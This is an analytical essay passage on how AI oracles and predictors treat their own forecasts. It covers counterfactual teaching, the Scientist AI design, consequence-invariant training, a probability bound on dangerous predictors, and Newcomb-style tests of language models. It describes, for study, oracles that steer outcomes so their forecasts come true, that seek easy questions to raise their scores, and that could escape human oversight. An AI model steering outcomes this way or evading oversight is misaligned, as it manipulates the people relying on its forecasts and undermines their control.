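An expert has to be available throughout training, because recordings can't replace her. If she opens box 1 in a recording but the network picks box 2, the recording doesn't show what she would do after box 2. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because the hidden facts may have been different in that game. Even a collection of every possible game would have this problem, which Ortega and colleagues leave unsolved. It matters for language models because most of their early training uses text whose writers knew things they didn't write down.

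The draw must also be unpredictable. If an outsider could foresee it and put the prize in the box the network was about to open, the network would find the prize every time and learn to expect it. Counterfactual teaching therefore produces the counterfactual framing only if nobody predicts the network's actions during training.

### How the Scientist AI predictor uses the idea

The Scientist AI predictor applies the same principle by treating a released answer as an intervention that can change its beliefs about the future but not about the past. The design stops released answers from sending a learning signal back to the predictor, which Heitzig considers mechanically the same as counterfactual teaching. The resemblance is only partial, because no expert corrects the predictor's answers.

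Instead, Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor on statements that contain do( ), generated from parts of causal models. They also suggest setting up toy situations in which a released prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. If the predictor reasons through a chain of events that includes one of its own answers, the training signal must not pass back through that answer.

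Their "past" covers everything that could have helped to cause the training data, and nearly everything else counts as the future. A trader might forecast Tuesday's answer on Monday, after the developers have stopped collecting data. His forecast could then belong to the "future", so the rule about the past wouldn't stop the predictor from revising its beliefs about the forecast. But in every causal model the predictor considers, causes must come before effects, so supposing a different answer on Tuesday can't change Monday's forecast.

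Each record in the data is also marked either as a direct fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as a communication act, meaning that a named source made a certain claim at a certain time. The predictor's forecast from last year would presumably enter the next dataset as a communication act. That should make the predictor less likely to confirm its own mistakes than a language model trained on its old output as ordinary text.

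If all this works, it prevents manipulation by the evidential route. But the predictor has to learn what do( ) means from examples. In a toy situation where the released number is random, nobody could have forecast it, so these examples don't teach the predictor to ignore the correlation between a number and forecasts of it. The training data should also include cases in which someone did forecast the number, with enough causal information to show that the number didn't cause the forecast.

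### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, developers may not reward, penalise or rank versions of the predictor by the effects of their deployed answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. This rules out training on users' reactions. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often, since that version may have been the best at making them come true. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, and developers may add what they later observe to the data for a new training run.

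Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version, which covers every way of swapping future events that leaves the past and all initial probabilities unchanged. It requires training to treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. If training favoured a predictor for bringing about one of two equally probable futures, swapping those futures would reverse the preference, which would violate the requirement.

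Their example is the earlier one of a number that rises or falls by one at each step, with a chance that depends on the announcement. Swapping "up" and "down" doesn't change the starting probabilities, so a predictor that passes the test must announce chances of a rise at +5 and −5 that add up to 100%. A predictor that steers the number towards +10 would have to announce a high chance of a rise at both, so it fails. A predictor that pulls the number back to zero from both sides passes, because swapping "up" and "down" leaves zero where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the test. It could matter for markets, since a price held near its starting point would also be easier to forecast.

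### The bound on dangerous predictors

Removing the reward for steering doesn't guarantee that training will never produce a predictor that steers. Bengio and colleagues therefore try to limit the probability of ending up with a dangerous one. They first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, after a safety filter, would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount compared with never answering. (The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) The result is

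P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R and C are defined over groups of possible predictors that have the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group.

If C is a thousand, the probability is at most one in a billion when R is one in a trillion, but when R is one in a thousand the bound is 1, which gives no protection. The proof only multiplies and adds shares, so the protection depends on whether C and R are actually small.

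Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor acts as the safety filter for a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the errors may not be independent, because one mistaken belief, such as that flattering a lonely person is harmless, could produce all of them. If 1% of predictors held that belief, 1% would make all 10,000 errors.

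They expect C to be small because training receives no signal about which predictors are dangerous. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident, if something that makes a predictor easy to train also makes it dangerous. Nobody can compute C or R in practice, but researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

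Besides the neutral prior and data discussed earlier, the overall safety case assumes something else that isn't in the formula, which is a safety filter that would be adequate even if the predictor were perfectly honest. This assumption could fail because many releases that each look safe could add up to something harmful. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or interactions between predictors. It also wouldn't cover a trader who moved a price forecast by 1, unless someone had specified that as the harmful event.

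So far this argument is about a design, and there is no trained predictor to test it on. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting data into facts and claims must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm for doing it. They also don't intend to start from an existing language model, although they think retraining one could provide some early evidence.

### Different oracles that fit the same data

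Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that learns from historical data, where none of its predictions could have affected the outcome. Many different ways of treating its own answers fit such data equally well, and they lead to different predictions only when the oracle's answers start to have effects.

They can differ widely. In the earlier stock market example, announcing a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a rise makes that the true chance, but the chance is 50% if nobody hears a forecast.

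| What the oracle learned to do | Its forecast |
|---|---|
| Predict a world in which nobody reads the answer | 50% |
| Report a probability that is true once announced | 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on how it breaks ties |
| Maximise its expected score on this question | 10% or 90% |
| Maximise its total score over all questions | Whichever makes its later questions easiest or fewest |

Fewer questions help in the last row because the best quadratic score is zero, so each further question can only lower the total. If accurate answers earned points instead, the oracle would have an incentive to seek a rapid stream of easy questions. Rubi and Johannes also describe an oracle whose goal is for its forecast to prove as accurate as possible. If it can later influence the outcome, it will try to make the forecast come true.

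Even this example doesn't distinguish an evidential oracle from a causal one. The two differ only if someone has forecast the oracle's answer, and historical data contain no such cases either. So a low loss on that data doesn't show which framing the oracle has.

Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, which ignores every connection between its prediction and the world, but they don't know how to make training more likely to produce one. Keeping the oracle unaware of its own existence might work, but developers would have to remove every clue from the data, and the oracle might infer that it exists from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions."

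Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem in theory by using a loss that covers questions about the predictor's own answers as well as questions about the past. Only the honest predictor has zero loss on all these questions. Such a loss is hard to build because historical data don't include what would have happened if unreleased answers had been released. The predictor would have to learn these cases from its causal models and from toy examples.

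Most of the habits in the table are simple to describe, and none requires 10,000 separate errors. If random initialisation or training favours simple habits, steering could be more common among low-loss predictors than the argument from coordinated errors suggests.

### Learning from rewards

Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results and provides evidence that historical data lack. What the system learns from Newcomb's problem then depends on what the predictor can foresee.

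Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and compares its average winnings from each choice. If the predictor foresees each choice with 99% accuracy, taking one box pays far more on average. The learner soon takes one box, as evidential decision theory recommends, although nobody programmed it with a decision theory.

Now suppose the predictor knows only how often the learner currently takes one box, say 80% of the time, and fills the opaque box with that probability. Taking one box then pays $800,000 on average, and taking both pays $801,000. The learner starts taking both boxes more often, so the predictor fills the opaque box less often. The learner ends up with about $1,000 a round, as a causal chooser would.

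The learner can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own history. Suppose it takes one box in 80 of its first 100 rounds and in 20 of the next 100, and the predictor fills the opaque box at the same rates. Within each period, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more on average. Over all 200 rounds, however, taking one box averages $680,000 and taking both averages $321,000. The learner's changing habits confound the comparison, because it made most of its one-box choices when the opaque box was usually full.

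An oracle trained on the scores of its released answers is in a similar position. If an outsider predicts each answer and makes m* score well whenever he expects it, training will reward m* until the oracle gives it regularly, whatever framing the oracle started with. Consequence-invariant training prevents this because the predictor is never trained on scores that depend on the effects of released answers.

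Reinforcement learning research also looks for agents that handle such problems better. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that causal and evidential decision theory both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. It favors agents that use sets of probability distributions, which do better in the worst case, according to the title. But earning rewards robustly is a different goal from answering honestly, since an oracle that reliably earned the million in Newcomb's problem could also be bribed.

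### Newcomb-like questions for language models

Researchers can also give language models these problems directly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) examines whether signals of similarity lead models to cooperate, and according to its subtitle, they can. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions about decision theory. One question concerns exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma, where one copy chooses first but the other can't see the choice. Another is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she faces Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. A third is whether waking up late causes heart attacks, given that a gene causes both.

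Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so that level of agreement counts as no similarity. Agreement of 80% would be about 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

How often two models agree on the questions doesn't measure how likely they are to make the same move in a game. Some questions are about attitudes and others test whether a model can work out an answer, so two models may agree because both reason well, even if they would choose differently. An evidential player's decision depends on the probability of a matching move. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, it cooperates if it thinks its partner will match its choice more than about 50.05% of the time.

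Evidential and functional decision theory both recommend cooperating more with a similar partner, so a model that does this could be following either. It might also just be imitating people, who often favour those who resemble them.

We can infer little from this kind of evidence about how an oracle would treat its own forecasts. A model can recommend taking one box in a written puzzle but ignore what its own answer indicates when it forecasts a price, or do the reverse. The Scientist AI predictor would also be trained differently from these models, so their choices aren't a guide to its behaviour.

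A more direct test would have a model guess between two equally likely possibilities and then estimate the chance that its guess was right. An estimate well above 50% would suggest that it was treating the guess as evidence. Another test would ask for a share-price forecast and vary the chance that a trader has predicted the answer. In the earlier example with a 50% chance that the trader exists, an evidential oracle would raise its forecast by up to about 9.5, whereas a causal oracle that thought the trader had probably expected an honest answer would raise it by only about 0.2.
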